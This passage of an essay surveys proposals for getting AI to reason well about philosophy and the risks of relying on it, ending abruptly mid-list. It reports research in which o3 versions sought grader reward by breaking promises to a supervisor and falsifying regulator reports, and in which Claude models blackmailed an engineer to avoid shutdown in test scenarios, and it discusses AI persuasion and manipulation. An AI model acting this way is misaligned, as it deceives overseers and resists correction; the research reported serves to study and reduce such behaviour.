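A commenter on Dai's 2019 post proposed a method meant to avoid relying on any single theory or definition. Researchers would build better and better models of philosophical reasoning. They would compare the models with one another, with human reasoning kept out of the training data, and with groups of people who think under protected conditions. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, the researchers would choose an action that most of the models rated as good. The models wouldn't all have to reach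 the same answer, as long as each rated the others' answers as acceptable.

Dai thought this might work but considered it much riskier than understanding philosophy or consulting protected humans. The models might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody would test because nobody yet knew they existed. In decision theory, for example, models built in 1955 could have agreed with one another, and with every living expert, about insurance, investment and gambling. They would have passed every test, but nobody could have tested them on Newcomb's problem because William Newcomb hadn't yet thought of it.

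Agreement among models is good evidence only if they make different mistakes. If each of five models has a 20% chance of overlooking a flaw, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five overlook it is $0.2^5$, or 1 in 3,125. If they all learned the same blind spot from the same books, the chance is 1 in 5. Models trained on human writing are likely to be closer to 1 in 5.

A participant in a later discussion suggested simulating a wide range of civilisations, to avoid the same traps, and looking at which philosophical conclusions they reached. Somebody replied that only an odd society could do this. It would have to be bad at philosophy, know that it was, and have a lot of computing power. It would also have to be coordinated well enough that nobody used the computing power to build an AI that took charge.

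### A ladder of graders

Adelstein starts from the idea that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. For example, it is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit is doing very good work than to match it. Adelstein suggests using this difference to build a ladder:

1. Human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, whether or not they agree with the conclusions.
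2. Developers modify the AIs to do better, until they are somewhat better at philosophy than the philosophers.
3. Those AIs grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.

A grader could still treat a wildly wrong conclusion, such as that the Earth is flat, as a sign of bad reasoning. Developers could also train several different AIs at each stage and trust the conclusions they agree on. Adelstein admits that the AIs may not converge, since the best possible Kantian may be no better or worse a philosopher than the best possible utilitarian.

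A reader on the website of Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, asked why anyone should think recognising good philosophy is easier than doing it. Parfit is a rather easy case, because his readers have decades of other people's opinions to guide them, whereas the graders would have to judge arguments nobody had seen before.

Even good graders could fail over many rounds. As a toy calculation, suppose that each round has a 95% chance of preserving sound standards, and that once the standards have gone wrong they stay wrong. The chance that they are still sound after ten rounds is

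$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Now suppose that errors can be repaired. Let $r$ be the chance that a round restores sound standards after they have gone wrong, and $p_n$ the chance that they are sound after $n$ rounds. Then

$$p_{n+1} = 0.95\,p_n + r\,(1 - p_n)$$

| Chance of repair per round | Sound after 10 rounds | Sound after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 8% |
| 20% | 81% | 80% |
| 50% | 91% | 91% |

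Even fairly unreliable correction is therefore enough to stop the decline. The ladder would also do much better if its graders became more reliable with each generation. If each generation made half as many errors as the one before, the standards would survive ten rounds about 90% of the time without any repairs.

But a grader with bad standards won't notice that they are bad, so someone else has to. Human philosophers could do this in the early rounds, while they can still follow the arguments. Later, the developers would need other AIs that hadn't inherited the same mistake.

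Research on coding gives a more specific reason to worry about the ladder. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores an AI's work, and developers adjust the AI to get higher scores. The AI may learn to do what people want, or it may learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell from the AI's behaviour which of the two it has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished them by changing what an AI believed about its grader.

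The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned, for example, that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leaders preferred single ones, and the other learned the reverse. If each copy follows the preference it learned for the grader, the model is seeking reward. The documents had to give the grader and someone else opposing preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it and follow it to please them.

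They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the versions differed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and weaker on the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

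They then turned to honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't complete its task without the tool. The figures show how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

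According to the documents in both conditions, OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The researchers found a similar pattern in a test where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

These were versions of an old model without safety training, and the tests had nothing to do with philosophy, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to the ladder. The method also makes mistakes. When Højmark and colleagues tried it on models they had deliberately trained to please one party, it usually identified that party, but it failed on three of four tests for the model trained to please users. Still, the ladder depends on AIs learning to reason well from graders, and here training made a model more attentive to what its grader wanted. More varied training might not help, because a reward-seeking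 model that correctly guesses what the grader wants would get top scores on every task. If a coding model writes to please its grader, a customer may discover the faults by running the program. Persuasive but bad philosophy can't be tested that way, and the ladder would make the AI that wrote it the next grader.

### Rules that work where answers can be checked

The researcher Carl Shulman has a plan that relies less on anyone's opinion of an argument. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he described how AI could extend expert advice to subjects that people now treat as matters of judgment, including history, foreign affairs and philosophy. Adelstein credits him with a procedure for philosophy and considers it arguably the most promising one available:

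1. Developers train several superintelligent AIs on different "epistemic constitutions", which are rules about how to reason. One might trust intuitions about cases while another trusts general principles, or one might care more about simplicity and another about fitting the data.
2. They find out which AIs do best in verifiable domains such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. They ask the winners philosophical questions and trust the answers, perhaps after combining several winners' views to reduce the effect of any one constitution's quirks.

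An AI can't make a forecast correct by arguing persuasively for it, so the plan avoids many of the ladder's problems. Methods that people have checked do sometimes lead to conclusions that nobody can check. One of Adelstein's readers pointed out that our belief that stars continue to exist beyond the edge of the visible universe comes from well-tested physics and owes little to philosophers.

Decision theory is a hard test for the plan. Imagine two AIs that differ only in that one follows causal decision theory and the other evidential decision theory. They prove the same theorems, make the same forecasts about the weather and buy the same insurance. Let $D$ be their results in all these tests, and let $C$ and $E$ be the hypotheses that the causal or the evidential theory is correct. By Bayes' rule,

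$$\frac{P(C \mid D)}{P(E \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid C)}{P(D \mid E)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(E)}$$

Because both theories lead to the same results, the first fraction on the right is 1, and no number of correct forecasts would change the odds between them.

The testers could add games in which somebody predicts what the AIs will do, and count the winnings. But they would have to decide which games to count, and in doing so they would take a side in the philosophical dispute. In counterfactual mugging, the AIs that refuse to pay finish ahead if the testers count only games in which the coin landed tails, but the AIs that pay finish ahead if they count all the games.

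The plan would still filter out a lot of bad reasoning. An AI with inconsistent degrees of belief would lose money to a bookmaker, and one that favored simple theories too strongly would make poor forecasts. But these tests can't reward an AI for being right about a question on which all good forecasters would do equally well.

Adelstein accepts that science and ethics may need different ways of reasoning. He hopes superintelligent AIs would at least lack common human biases, such as our failure to feel the difference between a large number of victims and a much larger one. If this plan can't provide good philosophical answers, he finds it hard to see how anyone could be assured of them.

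In the comments on Forethought's website, a reader answered that people could reason carefully about how philosophy differs from domains where answers can be verified, and adjust for the differences. A reply suggested also testing the AIs on philosophical questions whose answers people are already confident about. The first reader thought this suggestion left out the important question of whether an AI's rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves, and didn't explain how to decide which answers are right. For example, academic specialists and LessWrong's decision theorists would mostly disagree about which answer to Newcomb's problem is right.

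### Carlsmith's research list

Carlsmith proposes a programme of research instead of a single procedure. It has seven parts:

- Collect first-rate examples of philosophical reasoning and train AI on them. He especially wants examples of people who have to extend a concept to a new case in the middle of a real decision, which academic papers rarely show.
- Train related skills, such as logic, legal analysis, well-calibrated forecasting, scientific creativity and sensitivity to language.
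- Have the best human judges evaluate AI's reasoning, including reasoning they couldn't have produced themselves.
- Use AI to help people evaluate work that is beyond even those judges, which researchers call scalable oversight.
- Study how AI generalises. For example, researchers could let AIs revise their own ethical views, or even modify themselves in a contained setting, and see where they end up.
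- Develop tools for looking inside AI systems, so that people can judge how a system reached an answer as well as the answer itself.
- Get AI to help with all of this.

In a January 2026 comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dai wrote that the essay didn't emphasise the difficulties enough. Dai argued that human feedback is slow and expensive, that there is no trustworthy standard to check it against, and that human judgments stop being safe once a superhuman AI is optimising against them. Dai found the public results on scalable oversight underwhelming so far, and expected it to have extra trouble with philosophy. Dai also warned that an AI might seem competent while lacking important parts of human philosophy, and that people might discover this only when AI was ahead of them in most other fields.

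These are good reasons to expect the work to be hard, but they don't rule out progress. Anthropic's research on training its Claude models offers some encouragement about generalisation. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to stop behaving this way. It measured how often the model misbehaved in three kinds of scenario, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

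They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. This helped surprisingly little. They then produced new examples in which the AI also explained the ethical reasons for its choice, and these worked much better. In a third set, the AI faced no temptation itself but gave thoughtful advice to a user with an ethical dilemma.

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
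|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them and giving ethical reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on their dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice was much less like the test than the other examples were, but training on it achieved the same result with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on it also did best in a broader audit of misbehaviour. So it seems to have learned something more general than "don't blackmail engineers".

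The quality of the reasoning mattered a lot. Claude Sonnet 4 itself had drafted the advice and then rewritten it using the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out the rewriting, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. This modestly supports the idea behind the ladder, since a model produced examples that were better than its own usual conduct. But the model had a written standard to check them against, and philosophers have no such standard for open questions.

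In another set of experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefits of training on constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

The researchers worked mostly with small and medium-sized models, don't fully understand why the methods work, and don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so some of its earlier good behaviour seems to have depended on a character it was playing.

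A bigger limitation for philosophy is that everyone involved already knew blackmail was wrong. The experiments are about what Carlsmith calls disposition, because they test whether a model will act on reasons people have already found, not whether it can find better ones.

Researchers could test that with problems from history. They could train a model only on texts written before 1960, ask it to look for faults in expected utility theory, and see whether it noticed that the formula allows two kinds of probability. People now know about that ambiguity, so they could grade the answer. The model would have far less text to learn from than current models do, so a failure might only mean that it was weak in general. A success would be the first good evidence that an AI can do what impressed Dai about humans.

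## Risks of relying on AI for philosophy

An AI that found the ambiguity in expected utility theory by itself would have philosophical ability, but it could still be dangerous to rely on. It might preserve a mistake that it doesn't regard as one, or take an irreversible step before anyone notices the mistake. It might persuade people of something false, or gain their trust before it deserves it. It might reason very well, but in a way that people would reject. Researchers have begun to measure persuasion in real models, but the case for the other dangers is mostly theoretical.

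### Self-improvement that keeps the error

Even an intelligent AI might repair only part of a fault in how it makes decisions. Causal decision theory provides an example. Suppose an AI that follows this theory can rewrite its own program at seven o'clock and will play Newcomb's problem later that evening. The predictor reads the AI's program to predict its choice and is right 99% of the time.

The rewrite affects the prediction if the predictor reads the program at eight, but if the predictor read it at six, nothing the AI does at seven can change what is in the opaque box. Let $p$ be the probability the AI assigns to the box being full.

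| | Successor takes one box | Successor takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Program read at eight | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Program read at six, by the AI's own calculation | $1,000,000 × *p* | $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 |
| Program read at six, actual average winnings | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The AI builds a successor that takes one box only when the prediction is made after the rewrite at seven. For earlier predictions, taking both boxes looks $1,000 better whatever $p$ is. Arbital's reference page *Son of CDT* describes this kind of successor. The successor does badly in the six o'clock game because a good predictor can work out from the old program which successor the AI will build, and so leaves the box empty.

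In symbols, an AI that rewrites itself at time $t$ chooses the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; E_t\big[V \mid \mathrm{do}(\pi)\big]$$

where $V$ is its winnings and $\mathrm{do}(\pi)$ means that it imagines installing policy $\pi$ and changes only what this would cause. It treats everything before $t$ as fixed, including forecasts of its own behaviour.

If the AI assigns a 1% chance to encountering an old prediction, it would value making an exception for old predictions at $10, which is more than a line of code costs. One commenter on LessWrong thought the AI would have no motive to make this exception, which is true if it is certain it will never encounter such a prediction.

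Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show how expensive this could be. A researcher steals the original program of an AI that uses causal decision theory, and considers releasing a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher can predict the AI perfectly and will release the virus only if the AI is going to pay. The AI knows this and can rewrite itself before the researcher decides. If it made itself refuse, the researcher would foresee the refusal and not release the virus. But the AI reasons that the prediction depends on the stolen copy, which its own choice can't affect. If the researcher expects payment, the virus will be released anyway, and paying will then be $50 million cheaper than refusing. So the AI stays willing to pay. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even spend $49 million to prevent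 anyone from making it refuse. It would then lose $149 million in total while believing it had saved $1 million.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that evidential decision theory has a similar problem. But the argument assumes that one-boxing is right, and most academic specialists disagree. They think the AI is correct to ignore a prediction it can no longer influence. An AI will judge proposed changes to its decision theory by the standards of its current theory, whether that theory is right or wrong, and we would want an AI with the right theory to resist a change to a wrong one.

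The best practical reply is that a corrigible AI would let its overseers install the fix even if its own theory advised against it, but the overseers would still have to know what to install. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) defends a theory under which an agent one-boxes whether the predictor read its program before or after the rewrite. The agent imagines its decision procedure giving a different output, and imagines how everything that depends on that output would change, including other people's predictions. To do this, it needs a map of these dependencies, and the paper concedes that nobody knows how to construct one from observation and experiment.

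Nobody has seen an AI preserve a fault in this way. The result concerns an idealised agent, and developers don't build today's models to follow any single decision theory.

### Threats, commitments and distant bargains

A fault in an AI's decision theory does more harm if the AI can do something irreversible before anyone corrects it. Giving in to threats is one such fault. Evidential agents are vulnerable to a different trick from the one that works on causal agents. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI investor that sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the AI would pay $100 million if asked. The researcher asks for the money only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI won't pay.

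When the AI receives the request, an evidential calculation favours paying, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. But paying does nothing to prevent one. The average losses, in millions of dollars, are

$$\text{an AI that pays: } 0.996 \times 100 + 0.004 \times 150 = 100.2$$

$$\text{an AI that refuses: } 0.996 \times 0 + 0.004 \times 150 = 0.6$$

A causal agent refuses here, though it pays the blackmailer with the virus.

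The natural defence is to commit in advance to never giving in. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) explains why this can make things worse. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve, but if both do this at once, they crash. Agents that care only about consequences therefore have a reason to commit before their rivals do, possibly before they have thought things through.

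*The Commitment Races problem* describes two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely but disagree about which demands count as bullying. One judges fairness by the Nash solution, which makes the product of their gains as large as possible. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each AI the same fraction of the most it could use. Suppose they have 100 units to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first AI can use all 100 units, but the second can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives about 67 to the first and 33 to the second. If the first AI has committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second to Nash, each will see the other's demand as bullying, and they will end up at war although both wanted only to be fair.

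Kokotajlo considers the objection that damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that an AI can bind itself just by changing its code, and that its reputation may restrain it less than it would a person. Others have pointed out in later discussions that bullying works only against those who give in, so an AI that expects to meet many agents that usually resist would waste resources by trying it. This is a good reason to doubt that races are inevitable, and Kokotajlo himself isn't certain that the problem is a big one. It is less reassuring about a single encounter with enormous stakes, where one mistake is enough to cause disaster.

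An AI might also try to bargain with distant agents that it can never contact, by predicting what they would agree to. If it judged them wrongly, it might never find out. In a fictional dialogue posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2025, two copies of a well-meaning AI discuss such a bargain. One copy estimates a probability of 0.213 that certain distant superintelligences make decisions the way it does. The other asks why they should trust the principles behind that number. The first says that those principles have led to good forecasts, but can't explain why this makes them reliable here. The copies then decide to consult an idealised version of their developers' opinions, and realise that they don't know what "idealised" means.

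The post recommends early work on questions that meet two conditions: the answers affect what counts as a catastrophic mistake, and no test can settle them. It lists eight areas:

- metaphilosophy, including which kinds of reflection count as progress and which are just drift
- what makes a belief rational when the evidence doesn't settle the matter
- what is fundamentally real, which affects what kind of thing an agent is
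- how to decide when there are important possibilities you haven't thought of
- how far an agent with limited computing power should imitate an ideal one
- anthropic reasoning
- decision theory, including what it means to make a commitment
- what to do when you are unsure which theory of ethics, knowledge or decision is right

People don't have to answer all of these questions before they build powerful AI. But the first AIs they consult will need reasonable starting attitudes, because those attitudes will influence how later AIs approach the same questions.

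An AI can make a bad commitment simply because it hasn't yet thought of a better one. Suppose it is so averse to conflict that it commits to accepting any offer above 20% of a disputed prize. The other side will offer 21%. With more thought, the AI might have found Yudkowsky's proposed policy of rejecting unfair offers just often enough to make them unprofitable. If the prize is 100, an offer of 21 leaves the other side with 79. If the AI accepts that offer slightly less than 63% of the time, the other side can expect less than 50 and would do better to propose an even split.

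An AI can avoid most of the danger by declining to make commitments, or bargains with agents it can never contact, until somebody understands them, unless waiting itself puts the AI at a disadvantage, as it does in a commitment race. There is no evidence that anyone has ever struck such a bargain, and whether it makes sense to try depends on disputed questions in decision theory.

### Arguments that persuade without being right

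In 2018 Dai described two ways in which AI could corrupt human values, one of them accidental. Dai saw no reason to think that human values cope better with unfamiliar situations than machine learning systems do. A well-meaning AI could give people so much power, or change their circumstances so fast, that their moral habits no longer applied. While trying to find out what they liked most, it might discover something as irresistible as a highly addictive game. It could also answer a sincere request for moral advice with an extremely persuasive but wrong argument.

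The other danger is deliberate manipulation by AIs that serve somebody else. Dai thinks attackers have an advantage because they can easily measure success by whether the target has adopted the new values. An AI defending the target has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to define the difference. People could block all outside messages, but then they would also miss the arguments they need for their own moral development. That would be a serious loss for somebody who is still unsure what matters, though a small one for a fanatic who wants only to glorify a god.

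*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) provides the best evidence that AI can become more persuasive while becoming less accurate. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with AI models set up to change their minds. In some versions, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and the AI sent that one. Among the open models tested, this increased the average change in opinion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

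The researchers also told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence. This made it more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For the most persuasive combination of methods, they estimated that conversations would change opinions by 15.9 points and that 29.7% of the AI's claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0% across all conditions.

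The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of how the models persuaded people, which was mainly by making many checkable claims. The models became less accurate as they made more of them. Telling one model to use invented information made it less accurate but no more persuasive, and another training method made models more accurate without making them less persuasive. But Hackenburg and colleagues could discover the problem only because political claims can often be fact-checked. If developers trained an AI in the same way to win arguments about population ethics, fact-checking could not show them how many of its arguments were bad.

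Accidental corruption is harder to observe. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI to analyse 1.5 million conversations between people and Claude from one week in December 2025. It found a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs in 0.076% of them, usually because Claude agreed too enthusiastically with something doubtful. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. In 0.048% of the conversations studied, there were signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief.

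Sharma and colleagues detected no cases in which a user had actually made moral judgments at odds with their own values, but they found conversations in which the AI declared somebody in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and advised the user on the relationship without asking what the user valued. One conversation rarely shows whether a person's values have changed, and such a change might take years. The study is therefore good evidence that obvious harm is rare, but weak evidence about gradual corruption. In separate user feedback data, people rated conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion positively more often than usual. Developers who relied on such ratings could end up rewarding the behaviour they wanted to prevent.

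A commenter asked Dai how a person's values could be corrupted, since there seems to be nothing else to measure them against. Dai answered that our values probably make sense only in a limited range of situations, and that outside it our judgments are almost random and shouldn't count as what we really want. This is plausible for someone who has just joined a cult. But people also change their values for good reasons, and to tell the difference we need some idea of what good reasoning about values is. Value corruption is therefore partly a problem in metaphilosophy, which is why nobody can simply train an AI to detect it.

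Instinct and explicit reasoning give people some defence. One commenter trusted gut feelings more than reflection, because they can stop someone whose grand theory calls for killing a whole class of people. An AI safety researcher noted that explicit reasoning has worked well in conditions very unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that the two can check each other, but pointed out that both can be wrong in the same direction, and that Nazism and cults, which had only human persuaders, have got past both.

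### When asking changes the answer

Carlsmith warns that an AI that can predict people well enough may determine their answer by how it words the question. This makes it hard for the AI to use their answers to resolve doubts about manipulation.

Suppose an AI health adviser is considering whether it may tell a patient a true but frightening story to get her to take her medicine. It knows she would say yes if it asked whether it could help her picture the consequences of stopping, but no if it asked whether it could use her fear to change her behaviour. Both questions describe the story honestly, so the AI determines her answer by choosing which one to ask.

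The AI could ask both questions, but their order might matter. It could ask which wording she prefers, but that question also needs a wording. If it tossed a coin to choose the wording, her answer would depend on chance instead of on the AI, but it still wouldn't be up to her. A more promising rule is to tell the story only if she would give permission under every fair wording of the question. That would work well for a health adviser most of the time. But leaving the story out also influences what she does, and could lead to her death. And to decide which wordings are fair, the AI already needs to know something about what manipulation is. Carlsmith thinks that questions about honesty may raise similar problems.

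Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of their early 2025 models personal information about the people they were talking to, such as their initial opinions, age and politics, but this increased persuasion by only 0.43 percentage points on average. People may also be unwilling to have long, demanding political conversations outside a paid study. The manipulation case is therefore a prediction about much more capable systems. It doesn't depend on bad intentions, since an AI that sincerely wants to respect the patient's wishes has the same problem.

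### Trusting AI too early

AI might also get good enough at philosophy for people to trust it, but not good enough to deserve that trust. Dai has pointed out that hardly anyone relied on AI for philosophy while it was obviously bad at it. If AI seems to improve faster than it does, many more people may rely on it, and it could be hard to persuade them to stop.

Even careful reviewers can end up accepting mostly wrong answers if right answers are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI's solution to an open philosophical problem is right 10% of the time, and that expert reviewers accept 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. The chance that an accepted solution is right is

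$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3} = 25\%$$

If the AI then becomes more persuasive and the reviewers accept 60% of its wrong solutions, the chance that an accepted solution is correct falls to about 14%. The reviewers would accept 63% of all solutions instead of 36%, and would see the increase as progress.

People mistake wrong philosophical answers for right ones even without AI. Dai once discussed this problem with an AI safety researcher who, as Dai recalled, used to say that he had solved metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. Dai had found the solution unsatisfactory. He told the researcher that he didn't mind if people tried to solve philosophical problems and failed, but feared that they would believe wrong answers were right. He noted that the people who came up with utilitarianism, Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff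 induction had all missed problems that others found later.

In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, Dai argues that safety research can itself contribute to false confidence. Company leaders and governments are unlikely to release an AI while it has an unsolved problem that they understand, but they may well release one with a problem they don't see. Suppose the problems they understand will take three years to solve and the obscure ones five. They will release the AI after three years, with two years of work left on the obscure problems. If researchers solve the understood problems in two years instead, the AI will be released a year earlier, with three years of work left on the obscure ones. Dai concludes that work on the problems leaders already understand may do little to reduce the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe, or may even increase it.

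This conclusion seems too strong. It assumes that leaders will wait for the visible problems to be solved, but competition may push them to release the AI anyway. In that case, solving those problems could prevent a disaster without bringing the release forward. Some work also helps with both kinds of problem. For example, better tools for inspecting an AI could reveal both a plan to deceive its users and a gap in its philosophical reasoning.

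*Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* counts AI's philosophical competence among the problems that decision-makers still mostly fail to see. It suggests that future AI advisers might understand such problems even if people don't. But many of the problems are philosophical, so the advisers would need philosophical competence, which they may lack.

The best protection is an AI that can detect when it has not reached a justified answer. This depends partly on calibration. A calibrated AI is right about 70% of the time when it assigns an answer 70% confidence. Developers can train this skill on forecasts and other questions with known answers, and it may carry over to philosophy. Nobody can check directly whether it has, because that would require knowing the answers to many open philosophical questions.

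### Good reasoning that isn't ours

If good philosophy is partly particular to humans, an AI could reason without error and still reach conclusions we would reject. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that starts out committed to honesty, decides on reflection that honesty is misguided or less important than something else, and begins to deceive people. A human might never reach that conclusion, however long they thought about it. But there may be no fact that makes the AI's way of reflecting worse than ours, and no argument that would change its mind.

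The best reply is that values can be ours without being good. Natural selection shaped human values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors have descendants. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that this origin makes at least some of our values defective, and point out that such arguments call for drastic revisions. Suppose an AI tells us that we care far too little about strangers because our ancestors lived in small groups. It may have corrected a real bias, or it may have values that differ from ours. In either case, people would see only an intelligent system that disagreed with them.

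People could ask for the AI's reasons, but being convinced by them is weak evidence that the AI is right if it is very persuasive. They could also insist that an AI never act on such conclusions without their agreement. Overseers of a corrigible AI would do this, and might reject some true conclusions. That risk is probably worth taking as long as they can still reconsider the conclusions they rejected.

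Carlsmith suspects that a lot of philosophy is just clear thinking, logic and a preference for simple explanations, which other kinds of minds would probably share. If so, most of the danger is in ethics and in deciding how to extend concepts such as honesty. Current models also learn from human writing, which gives them a starting point close to ours. But nobody has run an experiment that could show where a model's values would end up after the equivalent of centuries of reflection.

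### Which mistakes would last

Carlsmith judges whether a philosophical mistake is catastrophic by whether it lasts. A mistake can last because people build a wrong answer into institutions they can't change, or because they leave it uncorrected for too long. The mistake may not involve a definite wrong answer. An AI that advises on how to settle space may need to give sensible weight to several theories of ethics, and could do lasting damage by being too sure of one. Carlsmith also thinks a bad approach to decision theory could be catastrophic in a conflict or a negotiation.

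The ability to correct mistakes is a strong safeguard against a mistaken opinion about personal identity, because someone can later publish a better argument. It doesn't help much once a mistake has led to a binding commitment. Value corruption is worse in one respect, because it can remove people's desire to correct the mistake. Someone who has adopted the wrong values sees no reason to go back, and may think that anyone who urges them to has been misled.

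Carlsmith's point that the worst behaviour is easy to recognise is also only partly reassuring, because neither the AI that pays the blackmailer nor the health adviser that picks the gentler question breaks an obvious rule.

A fair comparison with AI should also count the failures of human reasoning. People start wars over bad ideas, give in to threats and join cults. Dai acknowledges that new technologies would produce new addictions even without AI. In the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Shah questioned whether AI would widen the gap between technical and philosophical progress. He thought it might narrow the gap, because humans are only just capable of philosophy and so have a lot of room to improve, though he called these intuitions fragile and probably wrong. If AI did narrow the gap, refusing its help would also be a risk.

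The number of an AI's mistakes that become permanent matters more than how often it is wrong. Suppose people without AI would make 100 serious philosophical mistakes in a century and fail to correct one of them. An AI that made only 20 but left two uncorrected would be a worse choice to put in charge, even though it would be a much better philosopher. There is some reason to expect this pattern, because people disagree with one another and somebody usually objects to a bad idea, whereas millions of copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake at the same time.

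## Delaying the decisive choices instead

If permanent mistakes are the main danger, people could put off permanent choices until they are better at philosophy. Dai included this among his five routes in 2019, as a pause after AI arrives but before people settle space. By July 2026 he wanted the pause to come before superintelligent AI, because he thinks people are too flawed to build it safely.

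### The long reflection

The best-known version of this idea comes from the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides humanity's long-term strategy into three phases. In the first, people reach existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low" (quoted in *What is existential security*). An existential risk is anything that could permanently destroy humanity's potential, by extinction or otherwise. In the second phase, the long reflection, people take their time to decide what kind of future they want. They start building that future only in the third phase.

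The first phase is demanding because small risks add up. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, according to a review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If every century carried that risk, humanity's chance of lasting ten thousand years would be $(5/6)^{100}$, or about one in 80 million. For a 90% chance, people would have to cut the risk to about one in a thousand per century.

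*Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's commentary on the idea, quotes a passage in which Ord hopes the reflection will end in a final answer about which future is best. If moral questions have true answers, this may be the true one. If they don't, it may be the one people would converge on through an ideal process of reflection. If even that is impossible, Ord would look for the future that best reconciles the remaining views, perhaps by dividing the galaxies between them.

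MacAskill was more specific in two interviews in 2018. He imagined ten billion people spending ten thousand years debating what has value before anyone tried to settle the stars, and compared this to thinking for a while before choosing a career. Ten thousand years is the same fraction of a billion years as seven hours is of an eighty-year life. He wanted extinction risk close to zero first, and then a society that kept as many options open as possible. AI systems could contribute arguments and perhaps new moral experiences, but people would judge what was right, or hand over that judgment very gradually. He thought it would be reckless to tell obedient AIs to work out what is right and then do it.

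EA Forum's *Long reflection* collects several suggested lengths for the delay, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's "perhaps a million years". These figures reflect how little would be lost by waiting, relative to the length of the future. Nobody has estimated how long the philosophy would take, and it is hard to see how anybody could.

The blogger also asks who would do the reflecting. Ord compares it to the Renaissance, in which most people alive at the time had no part. People who spend centuries reflecting may conclude that anyone who disagrees with them hasn't reflected enough, and then give little weight to what those others want.

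### Why Dai wants a correction

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai explains why he thinks neither a pause nor a period of reflection would be enough. A pause would presumably give people time to make AI safer, but the same flawed people would still have to build it, oversee it and supply its values. The word "reflection" suggests that people mostly need more time to think. If that were the problem, an aligned AI could solve it by helping them think, or by thinking for them. Dai expects people to need a long process of repair, which may fail.

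He lists eight flaws:

1. People have no workable moral framework. Consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics all have serious problems.
2. They are bad at philosophy and at long-range strategy.
3. They don't realise how bad they are. Dai's examples include the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the early Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders tried to do as much good as possible while taking their own competence for granted.
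4. In practice, morality is partly a competition for status, and in most places careful philosophy and strategy lose people status.
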